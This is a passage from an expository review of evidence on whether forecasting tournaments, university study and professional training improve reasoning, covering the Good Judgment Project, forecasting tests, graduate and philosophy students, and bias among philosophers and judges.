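People who join a field often get little explicit teaching in how to reason and are expected to learn by doing the work. The tournaments offer a rough test of whether people learn this way, because many forecasters returned for another year and answered new questions alongside newcomers. If taking part improves judgment, untrained veterans should have beaten untrained newcomers.

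Untrained veterans did no better than untrained newcomers. In year 2, both groups averaged 0.39, and in year 3 the veterans did slightly worse, scoring 0.36 against the newcomers' 0.33 (lower is better). Chang and colleagues found that earlier participation alone did not significantly improve scores. Judging from their figures, only about 26 veterans remained in the year 4 comparison, so that year adds little evidence.

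Veterans had chosen to return, so they may have differed from newcomers in other ways. The project had also moved its top performers into separate teams, which made the remaining veterans look worse, though removing so few people would lower a group's average by less than 0.1 SD. Forecasters also had limited time to learn from mistakes in one year, because questions stayed open for about 102 days on average. Even so, they received exact scores and could compare themselves with others on a leaderboard, which is better feedback than most researchers get on their judgment.

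People who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, and Chang and colleagues argue that this "targeted practice" helped. But someone who revises a forecast in a question's final week has information that wasn't available in the first, so frequent revision would improve people's scores even if they learned nothing about forecasting.

Chang and colleagues combined scores from the Cognitive Reflection Test and tests of numeracy and of spotting visual patterns. People with higher combined scores at entry forecast better in all four annual tournaments. Questionnaires on open-mindedness and perseverance didn't reliably predict accuracy. However, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), a study of 743 participants from the first two years, lists open-mindedness as a predictor, along with cognitive ability and political knowledge.

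After year 1, Chang and colleagues found no sign that training helped more able people more or less than others. A group could therefore expect to gain from both selection and training. Together, all the measured traits, the training and the number of revisions explained only 10 to 20% of the differences in accuracy. Ability would probably explain more in the general population, because nearly everyone in the tournament was well educated.

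### Working in teams

In year 1, the project also randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, to work alone but see how the crowd's forecasts were distributed, or to join online teams of up to 25. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found that team members were the most accurate and people who worked entirely alone were the least accurate. Team members exchanged news articles, explained their forecasts and criticised one another's reasoning.

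The table shows average Brier scores in year 2 for questions that stayed open for at least a month, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

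Untrained people in teams did better than trained people working alone. But even the "untrained" teams were taught how to maintain high standards of evidence, explain forecasts and give constructive criticism, and a team without these norms might have done worse. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, an analysis of conversations among teams of forecasters, also suggests that such norms help. It found that more cooperative teams, and those that reasoned more explicitly in probabilities, made better forecasts. Nobody randomly assigned teams to be cooperative, however, so abler people may simply have formed better teams.

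Mellers, Ungar and colleagues didn't have team members go back to working alone afterwards, so the experiment can't separate a treatment effect from an environment effect. They didn't need to, because their goal was to win the tournament.

### The superforecasters

After year 1, the project took the five best forecasters from each of 12 experimental groups, about the top 2%. It called these 60 people superforecasters and put them into five elite teams of 12.

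Luck must have helped some of them. In December 2011, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which settled the question about the South and East China Seas in a way almost nobody had expected. Trained teams averaged a very poor 1.44 on it, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Someone who had rashly predicted violence would have gained a lot from that one event.

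In year 2, the superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin, whereas they would have been ordinary if luck had produced the whole ranking. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, despite the expectation of regression to the mean. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Under pure luck, about 2% would have.

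Existing skill can't easily explain the whole result either, because even a skilled group picked for extreme scores should regress somewhat toward the mean. People in the top 2% of a bell curve average about 2.4 SD above the mean. If scores in successive years correlated at, say, 0.7, the group should have been only about 1.7 SD above the mean the next year. A group that doesn't regress at all has probably improved or started working under better conditions.

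The superforecasters' conditions had changed a great deal, as they now had a flattering title and very able teammates. They averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions, compared with 61. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, they were also more likely than other groups to share relevant news and question their teammates. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

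That seems right, but we can't tell from the project how large each part was, because it moved all the top performers into elite teams at once. If it had moved a random half and left the rest in ordinary teams, comparing the two groups would have shown what the elite teams added. As it is, the superforecasters' success may reflect their original ability, their teammates, their new status or the extra hours all of this led them to put in.

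### Did the forecasters judge better or choose better moments?

All of this treats a better Brier score as a sign of better judgment. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the first two years of the tournament and argue that the scores reflect habits of answering as well as forecasting ability.

Timing alone can change a score more than training did. In year 1, untrained people working alone averaged 0.44 on forecasts made in the first week of a question and 0.31 on those made in the last week. That 0.13 difference is about three times the gap of 0.04 between trained and untrained forecasters in Chang and colleagues' figures for that year. Comparing people only with others who answered the same question controls for question difficulty, but someone who waits until the answer is nearly obvious will still look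 better than someone who answered early.

Hauenstein and colleagues used item response theory, a family of models that test designers developed for exams. In the simplest version, the chance that a person answers an item correctly is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a person one unit above it has a 73% chance. Neither number can be observed directly, so the model estimates both from all the answers. Researchers can then compare people who answered different items. *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* had already extended the approach to probability forecasts that people make at different times.

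In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers describes a reanalysis by Hauenstein and colleagues that separates a forecaster's ability from two strategic traits, one for choosing questions and one for timing. Once they controlled for such variables, the effects of training and teams on estimated ability shrank, largely disappeared or, in some cases, reversed. The strategic traits also distinguished superforecasters from other people, which makes it hard to say why superforecasters succeed.

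Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts are skills that an accurate forecaster must have. If training teaches people to skip questions on subjects they know nothing about, a model that adjusts for the choice of questions removes part of the benefit it is supposed to measure. The adjustment also creates a statistical problem, because random assignment makes trained and untrained people comparable as whole groups but does not guarantee that they remain comparable when a researcher looks only at those who behaved the same way after the training.

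In the 2014 paper, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues had also accounted for timing, but more simply than the reanalysis did. They adjusted for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question, and the benefits of training and teams remained significant. The two analyses therefore differ in how they account for timing. They also differ in what they estimate, since the 2014 analysis predicted scores and the reanalysis predicts an underlying ability.

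Whether the strategic habits matter depends on the forecaster's job. An intelligence analyst can't decline a question from the president or wait until the week before a crisis resolves to answer it. Researchers do choose their own questions, and choosing well is a large part of their job, but a prediction made when the answer is nearly public is of little use. On that view, Hauenstein and colleagues are right to want timing excluded from the measure, but their case for excluding the choice of questions is weaker.

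Mellers has proposed a joint experiment with her critics to settle the matter. Every forecaster would answer every question within the same period, and the researchers would again randomly assign training and teams. Fixing the choice of questions and the timing in advance would remove the need to adjust for them afterwards.

For now, random assignment supports the claim that training and teams improved scores in the tournament as the project ran it. It is much less certain that they improved anyone's judgment of a given question on a given day. The claim that some people are consistently better forecasters has firmer support. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied two seasons of another geopolitical tournament, using a method that accounted for when forecasts were made. Scores on intelligence tests taken beforehand consistently predicted accuracy,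 and they describe forecasting skill as a stable trait.

The superforecasters probably didn't win through strategy alone either. They answered more questions than ordinary teams, which suggests they weren't avoiding the hard ones. They were also far ahead on forecasts made in the first week, averaging 0.25 to the trained teams' 0.40 (lower is better), so they weren't simply waiting for the news. But these averages don't fully adjust for which questions people picked, and they can't separate talent from the benefits of an elite team.

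### Picking forecasters with a test

Finding good forecasters through a tournament takes months. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein and colleagues, 2024) presents a one-hour alternative and reports that scores on it explain 75% of the variance in people's accuracy across a wide variety of events, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87 between scores and accuracy. Psychologists call this kind of correlation a selection test's validity.

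With a validity that high, the top fifth of applicants by test score would average about 1.2 SD above the mean of all applicants in actual accuracy. If the test explained only 15% of the variance, in the middle of the range that Chang and colleagues found for their whole set of predictors, the top fifth would average about 0.5 SD above the mean. An hour of training improved accuracy in the tournament by 0.3 to 0.6 SD, even on the favourable reading.

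The two percentages aren't strictly comparable. The new test includes real forecasting questions, the same kind of task it is meant to predict, which should help it beat puzzles and questionnaires. In the format Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues describe in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, a person gives five increasing estimates of a future quantity, which together show how likely the person thinks different values are. Tests also tend to predict less well in new groups than in the group used to choose their questions.

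An organisation that used the test to admit only the top quarter would also reject one superforecaster in three, since only two thirds of them scored above the 75th percentile. More surprisingly, the top 20% of people who took the test were about as accurate as the superforecasters, who had once ranked in the top 2%. The test-takers may have been an able group. Or superforecasters may be less exceptional when they answer a short test without their teammates or months of news to follow, as one would expect if elite teams and effort had accounted for part of their lead.

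A high score also doesn't show that talent is inborn. Sensitivity to base rates (how often something happens in general) and skill at updating probabilities on new evidence predicted accuracy even after the developers adjusted for general intelligence, and the Good Judgment Project taught both. An applicant may do well because of a statistics course, in which case the organisation that selects this person benefits from the effect of training that someone else provided.

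In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), Himmelstein and colleagues also try to shorten selection further by choosing tests to match each person's skill level. Short tests could also help measure whether a field improves its members' reasoning, because entrants could take them on their first day and again years later, while a tournament is too slow and expensive for that.

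### Superforecasters and experts on AI progress

General forecasting skill is most valuable if it carries over to subjects in which the forecaster has no special training. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides a test of this. It put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025.

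Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
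| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Knowledge of the field seems to have mattered more on these questions than a good record of forecasting world politics. But the same rapid progress in language models lay behind all four results, so they are more like one large surprise than four separate tests. The experts' advantage may also come partly from selection by belief, because people who expect rapid progress in AI have more reason to make it their career. The experts would then have done better on these questions even if their reasoning was no better.

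On climate technology, unlike AI, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' had been $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, where superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both subjects the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them more accurate only where the technology developed slowly.

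Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts working in their own subjects, despite lacking the specialist knowledge. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 SD below the typical participant. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about 1 SD, more than the gap between any two groups of participants, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

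The institute had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose views on long-term dangers deserve more trust. It found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters thought this 1% likely, and domain experts 9%.

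## Students followed through a course of study

People usually pick up a field's ways of reasoning over several years of study. Researchers can look for this change by testing students at the start and end of a course. Selection remains a problem because researchers can't choose who studies what, but comparing students from several subjects on several kinds of reasoning helps. If psychology students improve at statistics while law students don't, growing older can't fully explain the improvement.

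### Four graduate programmes

For centuries educators believed that studying arithmetic, logic or Latin trained the mind in general, an idea known as formal discipline. Psychologists rejected it in the early twentieth century, after experiments in which people who practised one task hardly improved at similar ones. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) argued that those experiments had covered too few kinds of rule. People already use rough versions of some rules, such as trusting a large sample over a small one, and working in a field where they use such a rule every day might help them refine it.

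Researchers at the University of Michigan gave a reasoning test to graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry, some in their first year and others in their third. Two years later they retested 206 of the first-year students. One question was why no major league baseball player has ever finished a season with a batting average as high as .450, even though the leading batter averages about that after two weeks. The options included stress and improving pitchers, but the best answer was that a high early average may be a fluke. Another question was about a mayor who credited the police chief with a 12% fall in crime. The strongest evidence against the mayor's claim was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby.

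Other questions tested if–then reasoning. In one, an official at Manila airport must check that every passenger entering the country has had a cholera vaccination. Each passenger's form shows "entering" or "transit" on one side and a list of vaccinations on the other. The official needs to turn over the form marked "entering" and the one that lists only typhoid, because only those two could reveal a violation.

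The SD figures below follow from the published test statistics and group sizes.

| Field | Third-years' lead over first-years in statistics and methods | Same students two years later: statistics and methods | Same students two years later: if–then reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 1.3 SD | Improved | Improved |
| Medicine | 0.5 SD | Improved | Improved |
| Law | Under 0.2 SD, not significant | No significant change | Improved |
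| Chemistry | Under 0.3 SD, not significant | No significant change | No significant change |

All four groups improved slightly in verbal reasoning, which was tested to check for general growth. Practice at the test is unlikely to explain the gains, because another 129 medical students took it twice, six weeks apart, and did no better the second time. The retested students in the four fields had also started with similar scores in statistics and if–then reasoning.

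The gains match what each field teaches. Psychology students learn statistics while doing research, and medical students hear about false positives and decide whether a diagnostic test is worth its cost. Law students get a lot of practice with permissions and obligations. Chemistry students learned no statistics in their first two years. The pattern is less certain for if–then reasoning, because students' improvement did not differ significantly between fields.

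Thirteen of the 31 first-year chemists had left the programme by the time of the retest. Those who left had averaged 1,676 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an entrance exam for graduate school, while those who stayed had averaged 1,880. Comparing first-year with third-year chemists would therefore have made the programme look better at teaching reasoning than it was.

Lehman and colleagues then compared first-year and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the social branches of psychology, such as clinical and developmental psychology, first-years answered 40.5% of the statistics and methods questions correctly and third-years 64.2%. Scores did not differ significantly between first-years and third-years in the branches closer to natural science (47.4% and 36.1%) or in chemistry (29.0% and 33.8%). The contrast between the social and natural science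 branches of psychology is tentative, because the researchers split the psychology students only after finding a smaller overall gain than at Michigan, and the natural science branches supplied only 17 students.

People therefore seem to improve at the inferences their field uses. The improvement extended to problems outside the classroom, but perhaps only to problems similar to those their field studies. Several questions concerned crime, schools or exam scores, and psychologists learn how data on human behaviour can mislead. Nobody tested whether the same students would notice a missing control group in a claim about engine oil, for example.

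Lehman and Nisbett (1990) followed American undergraduates through four years of college. Among natural science students, those who took more mathematics courses improved more at if–then reasoning. Nisbett's *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* reports that a course in formal logic made no difference to such reasoning about everyday problems. Two years of graduate philosophy didn't help with it either, though they did improve some other kinds of deduction and the ability to come up with damaging counterarguments. Nisbett suggests that teaching works best when it builds on rules people already half know, which include those of probability but not the less intuitive parts of logic.

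### Mathematics students and logic

Lehman and Nisbett had used only four card problems to test if–then reasoning, and Nina Attridge and Matthew Inglis doubted that these could measure it properly. For *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, Attridge and Inglis gave 32 abstract problems to English sixteen-year-olds who had just chosen their subjects for the last two years of school. A year later, 44 mathematics students and 38 literature students took the test again.

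Each problem gave a rule, such as "if the letter is T, the number is 7", and a conclusion that might or might not follow. The mathematics students' answers changed significantly over the year, but the literature students' answers did not.

| Inference from the rule | Valid? | Mathematics students after a year |
|---|---|---|
| The letter is T, so the number is 7 | Yes | Accepted it more (0.41 SD) |
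| The letter isn't T, so the number isn't 7 | No | Accepted it less (0.61 SD) |
| The number is 7, so the letter is T | No | Accepted it less (0.47 SD) |
| The number isn't 7, so the letter isn't T | Yes | Accepted it less (0.45 SD) |

The mathematics students got better at three of the inferences and worse at the fourth. They seem to have started treating the rule as applying only when the letter is known to be T. Attridge and Inglis think this comes from solving equations, where students start from an assumption and work forward to its consequences. The students' teachers had not taught them any of this directly. Of 929 questions in recent exams for the course, only one contained an explicit if–then sentence.

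Results on the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test showed selection. At the start of the year, the mathematics students avoided the tempting wrong answer on an average of 1.79 questions, compared with 0.89 for the literature students. A year later the averages were 1.98 and 1.11. The gap had hardly changed, so mathematics had attracted more reflective students without making them noticeably more reflective. On the if–then problems, the two groups had started level and then diverged, so the same subject can select for one kind of reasoning and teach another.

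Test results also depend on when researchers begin testing. Inglis and Simpson, in *Conditional inference and advanced mathematical study*, tested mathematics undergraduates in their first days at a leading British university. These students already judged more inferences correctly than undergraduates in other subjects with similar intelligence scores, averaging 23.1 out of 32 against 20.6. The 33 mathematicians who returned at the end of the year had improved only from 24.8 to 25.3 on average, which could easily be chance. The school study suggests that some of the teaching had happened before university, so looking at that year alone would make it seem that mathematics only selects logical people.

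The matching by intelligence was imperfect, though. Inglis and Simpson matched the groups by dropping the 16 highest-scoring mathematics students and the seven lowest-scoring students in other subjects. Regression to the mean implies that the remaining mathematics students were on average somewhat more able than their scores indicated, and the remaining students in other subjects somewhat less able, so intelligence could still explain part of the gap.

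### Philosophy majors

Prinzing and Vazquez's 2024 review found inconclusive evidence that studying philosophy improves reasoning, although few subjects are promoted as openly for that benefit. First-week students were already far more reflective than the public, and a meta-analysis of 52 studies had found no greater gains in critical thinking from philosophy courses than from other courses. This agrees with the semester-long trial in which students made about as many errors after ordinary introductory philosophy classes as before.

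A year later, Prinzing and Vazquez had much better data, from surveys that American colleges gave to 649,511 students when they arrived and again when they finished. Of these students, 4,843 majored in philosophy. The surveys recorded exam scores and, in later years, answers to two questionnaires. Habits of Mind covers curiosity and intellectual rigour, and Pluralistic Orientation mostly measures open-mindedness.

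There was clear evidence of selection into philosophy. Students scoring one SD higher on the verbal SAT had 57% higher odds of majoring in it. Only about 0.75% of students chose the major, so this would raise a typical student's chance to about 1.2%. Scoring one SD higher on Habits of Mind was associated with 34% higher odds, and one SD higher on Pluralistic Orientation with 13% higher odds. Math SAT scores made no significant difference.

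The next table compares philosophy majors with everyone else at the end of college, after adjustment for starting scores. The starting score was the SAT for the exams and the student's earlier answers for the questionnaires.

| Measure | Philosophy majors' lead | Rank among majors |
|---|---|---|
| GRE, verbal | 0.48 SD | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 0.35 SD | 1st of 57 |
| Habits of Mind | 0.24 SD | 1st of 62 |
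| Pluralistic Orientation | 0.21 SD | 6th of 62 |
| GRE, quantitative | No significant lead | 30th of 57 |

Philosophy majors pulled ahead on the skills that philosophers practise, much as the graduate students at Michigan did, but not on the quantitative section (last row). If they were simply more diligent or better at sitting exams than their SAT scores suggested, they should have done better on that section too.

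### How much selection the adjustment leaves

Adjusting for SAT scores leaves some selection in the result, because the SAT is an imperfect measure of ability. The 57% higher odds imply that philosophy majors started about 0.45 SD ahead on the verbal SAT (the natural logarithm of 1.57, if scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width). If philosophy teaches nothing, and SAT and GRE scores correlate at 0.8 within each group, the majors would still be 0.45 SD ahead on the GRE. The adjustment would remove 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 SD of that lead, leaving roughly 0.09 SD due to selection.

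However, the published lead of 0.48 SD seems to be measured with a smaller SD than most studies use. The lead is 33 points on the GRE (573 against 540), so one SD is only about 69 points, which is probably the spread among students with the same SAT scores. If SAT and GRE scores correlate at 0.8, this spread would be √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of the full one. The remaining selection effect of 0.09 SD would then be 0.09 / 0.6 = 0.15 in the published units, or about a third of the lead in verbal reasoning. By the same conversion, the whole lead would be about 0.29 SD in the units that most studies use.

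Philosophy majors' lead on the LSAT is weaker evidence of an effect. The lead is only about two points on a scale that ends at 180, and adjusting for SAT scores can miss an advantage in logic that students had before college. Prinzing and Vazquez accept this, and propose giving students the same test at the start and end of college. They also suggest comparing philosophy majors with students who minor in it, since a real effect should grow with the amount of study.

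Students also decide whether to sit the GRE or LSAT. If average students in other subjects took these exams but only the best philosophy majors did, philosophy would look better than it is. Prinzing and Vazquez checked for this and found that students with higher SAT scores were more likely to take both exams, but this tendency was no stronger among philosophy majors than among others. The check can't detect differences in preparation. Philosophy majors were about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT, and someone who has planned on law school for years may practise for it more.

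As a further test, they estimated each student's chance of majoring in philosophy from SAT scores, academic confidence, sex, race, religion, politics, family income, parents' education and college. They gave more weight to students whose choice was unlikely, which makes the two groups more alike on these traits. The differences between the groups barely changed, at about 30 points on the verbal GRE, two on the LSAT and 0.3 SD on each questionnaire. Family background is therefore an unlikely explanation, but traits that the surveys didn't measure could still explain the differences.

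The questionnaires are the weakest evidence, since philosophy students may only have learned to describe themselves as open-minded. When Daily Nous' *The Benefits of Studying Philosophy* covered an earlier report on the same questionnaires, a reader, Justin Fisher, pointed out another problem: on most individual questions, philosophy majors started higher and then gained about as much as everyone else. Part of their overall advantage came from other students asking fewer questions in class over the course of college, while philosophy majors kept asking them. Another reader replied that the difference in overall growth was statistically significant, so the advantage wasn't just a higher starting point.

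A third reader noticed that some of the biggest differences concerned writing and revising papers, which a philosophy degree demands more than an engineering degree. Part of the growth could therefore be an environment effect. Students who revise essays because the course requires it may stop after graduation, and nobody surveyed these students later.

Students also reported their own exam scores. In August 2025 Daily Nous' *How to Show that Studying Philosophy Improves Thinking Skills* invited readers to design a better study. The philosopher Chris Surprenant remarked there that students often exaggerate their grades, but that this would bias the comparison only if philosophy majors exaggerated more than others, which he saw no reason to expect. He also thought the American Philosophical Association's journal was the worst place to publish the result if the aim was to persuade sceptics.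 The association also funded the research. Neither the choice of journal nor the funding points to an error, but a replication by people with nothing to gain would be more useful than another analysis by philosophers.

### A semester of moral philosophy

Exam scores don't show whether studying philosophy changes how people form their own opinions. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) reports on 137 Princeton students who took an introductory course in moral philosophy and 62 who didn't. At the start and end of the semester, the students used seven-point scales to rate how morally acceptable they found practices such as eating meat or restricting immigration, how far each judgment rested on intuition, and how far it rested on deliberation.

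Students in the course changed their views by 0.26 points more than the other students did. Their reliance on deliberation rose by 0.58 points more, and their reliance on intuition fell by 0.23 points more. They also became more confident, by 0.34 points. The two groups had started with similar views and similar attitudes to evidence, which makes selection a less likely explanation, though students had chosen to take the course.

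Oktar and colleagues found that students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more, while those who came to rely more on deliberation mainly became more confident. But each one-point fall in reliance on intuition was associated with only about 0.04 points of extra change in a student's views. If those figures use the same scales, the average fall of 0.23 points would account for about 0.01 of the 0.26-point change in views, so something else in the course must have caused most of the change for the average student. The link between intuition and changed views was stronger among students who had relied heavily on intuition at the start.

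None of this shows that the students' reasoning improved. Their views on eating meat can't be scored, because there is no agreed answer, and students who have just spent a semester hearing intuitions questioned may report relying on them less even if they don't. Greater confidence is welcome only if the new judgments are better. Half the class also spent part of its weekly discussions reflecting on how intuition can bias people, with little detectable effect.

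Another study tested whether philosophy students learn a general skill of judging thought experiments. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* reports that the students' judgments changed only in particular areas of philosophy, and only on some cases within those areas, whereas a general skill should have affected their judgments on all the cases.

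### Growth in other subjects, and a fairer test

Students who don't study philosophy improve as well. Huber and Kuncel's (2016) meta-analysis, which *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* describes as the most comprehensive, found small to moderate gains in critical thinking during college across all majors. The philosophy majors' adjusted leads are therefore measured against students who were also improving. If every subject improved reasoning equally, those leads would be zero, even if college had helped everyone a lot.

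Some of the general gain may come from growing up. A 1987 meta-analysis by MacMillan, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015), concluded that researchers could not easily separate the effect of college from "the maturational effects that occur despite college". In an analysis for the OECD, Dawber found that in most fields, students about to finish higher education generally outscored students who had just begun. But some of that difference may come from weaker students dropping out before the final test, as they did in chemistry at Michigan.

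Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) used natural experiments to study the effects of schooling in general. No comparable natural experiment exists for philosophy, so researchers would have to assign students themselves. In the August 2025 discussion at Daily Nous, David Wallace suggested paying students perhaps $1,000 to sign up for a philosophy course until it had at least twice as many applicants as places. A lottery would then decide who got in, and all the applicants would take the same reasoning test afterwards.

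Wallace's more ambitious version would offer $50,000 each to students who already planned to major in philosophy, if they agreed to a coin toss. Those who got heads would never take another philosophy course, and the rest could do as they liked. Researchers would compare the two groups three years later. Some of those free to continue would drop philosophy anyway, so the comparison would understate the effect of finishing the degree. It also wouldn't measure philosophy's effect on people who never wanted to study it.

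## How experienced professionals compare with novices and the public

Studies of experienced professionals usually test people years after they entered their field, so any advantage over novices or the public may reflect a combination of selection, attrition, training and environment. The lack of an advantage is easier to interpret. If professionals are as biased as the comparison group, none of these factors has eliminated the bias, though one may have reduced it while another increased it. Most of these studies test people alone, so they don't measure whether colleagues would have caught the errors.

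### Philosophers and the order of cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) found that the order in which moral puzzles were presented affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Their second study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), was designed to give expertise its best chance of reducing this effect. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

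The puzzles were versions of the trolley problem, which most philosophers know well. A runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the Switch case, the rescuer diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push case, the rescuer shoves a hiker into its path, and in the Drop case, the rescuer uses a lever to drop the victim there. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

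Across all participants, the average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 SD. People judged pulling the switch more harshly when they had just disapproved of pushing someone. The order also affected whether people judged the two cases equally bad. Of the professors specialising in ethics, 26% judged them equally bad when Switch came first and 56% when it came second.

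The second test used a problem about a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, and others read a similar problem about a nuclear accident. The table shows how many chose the gamble in the first such problem they saw.

| Group | Options described as lives saved | Options described as deaths | Difference |
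|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40 points |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to think about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long, but the order and wording of the cases affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or who said they already had stable opinions about them, were no less affected.

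The evidence is firmer for wording than for order. Based on the published percentages, order changed the share of people who judged the two trolley cases equally bad by roughly 14 percentage points among philosophers and 27 among other academics. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), but philosophers may still have some protection against order effects. In the 2012 study, the share of philosophers who endorsed the general principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect also differed by 16 points between the two orders. In the 2015 study, that share was about 60% in both orders.

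Some of these shifts might not be errors. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option better than if exactly 200 were saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in both problems, and it didn't. Experts should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

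Studies of other professionals and topics show similar results. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that personality was related to judgments about free will even among people with verified expertise in that debate. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a 2014 experiment by Reyna and colleagues in which the wording of the disease problem swayed intelligence analysts more than it swayed college students. Philosophy majors' gains in verbal reasoning evidently don't guarantee that they will resist a leading description, even if they become professors.

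### Judges and lawyers inside and outside the law

Legal professionals did much better on a task from their own work. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to decide two invented cases. Each case depended on how an ambiguous law was interpreted, and the researchers varied a politically charged but legally irrelevant detail.

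In one case, the defendants had left large reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve on the Mexican border, where the law forbade depositing "junk" or "debris". Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people who crossed the border illegally, and the other half read that they were construction workers building a border fence.

Kahan and colleagues also measured participants' values. Among members of the public who favoured established authority and individual responsibility, 77% ruled against the aid workers but only 41% against the fence builders. Among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the fence builders. Most judges and lawyers found no violation in either version, whatever their values.

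In the second case, a police officer leaked confidential information to a family planning centre, and the researchers varied whether the centre supported or opposed abortion. The next table combines both cases and shows how much more likely people were to find a violation when that ruling suited their values than when it didn't.

| Group | Estimated bias | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 points | 16 to 28 |
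| Law students | 12 points | −2 to 26 |
| Lawyers | 2 points | −12 to 16 |
| Judges | −5 points | −17 to 7 |

Judges were clearly less biased than the public. The estimate for lawyers is less certain, since a bias of 10 points would also fit the data reasonably well. The students' result is consistent with anything from no bias to as much as the public's. The groups contain different people, so the table does not show that bias fades during a legal career. Many of the students attended Harvard or Yale, and few of them will become state judges.

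All four groups then rated the seriousness of risks such as global warming and legal marijuana, and the judges and lawyers divided along the same lines as the public. This counts against the idea that the legal profession simply selects people who are neutral about everything. It could still select people with a talent for legal interpretation, or the invented cases could have prompted judges to behave as they do in court.

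The legal cases were a better test of bias than the risk questions, however. In the legal cases, the researchers changed an irrelevant detail and measured its effect. They changed nothing in the risk questions, so people may have disagreed because they had read different things or cared about different harms. The judges resisted political bias in the legal cases but still disagreed about risks, and that disagreement isn't direct evidence that they reasoned badly.

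Kahan and colleagues attribute the results to "situation sense", the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's term for a trained ability to notice which features of a case matter. A lawyer who recognises a familiar problem about the scope of a law may hardly consider who left the water. The ability would help little with global warming, because lawyers aren't trained to identify the relevant facts there.

### Political experts, weather forecasters and physicians

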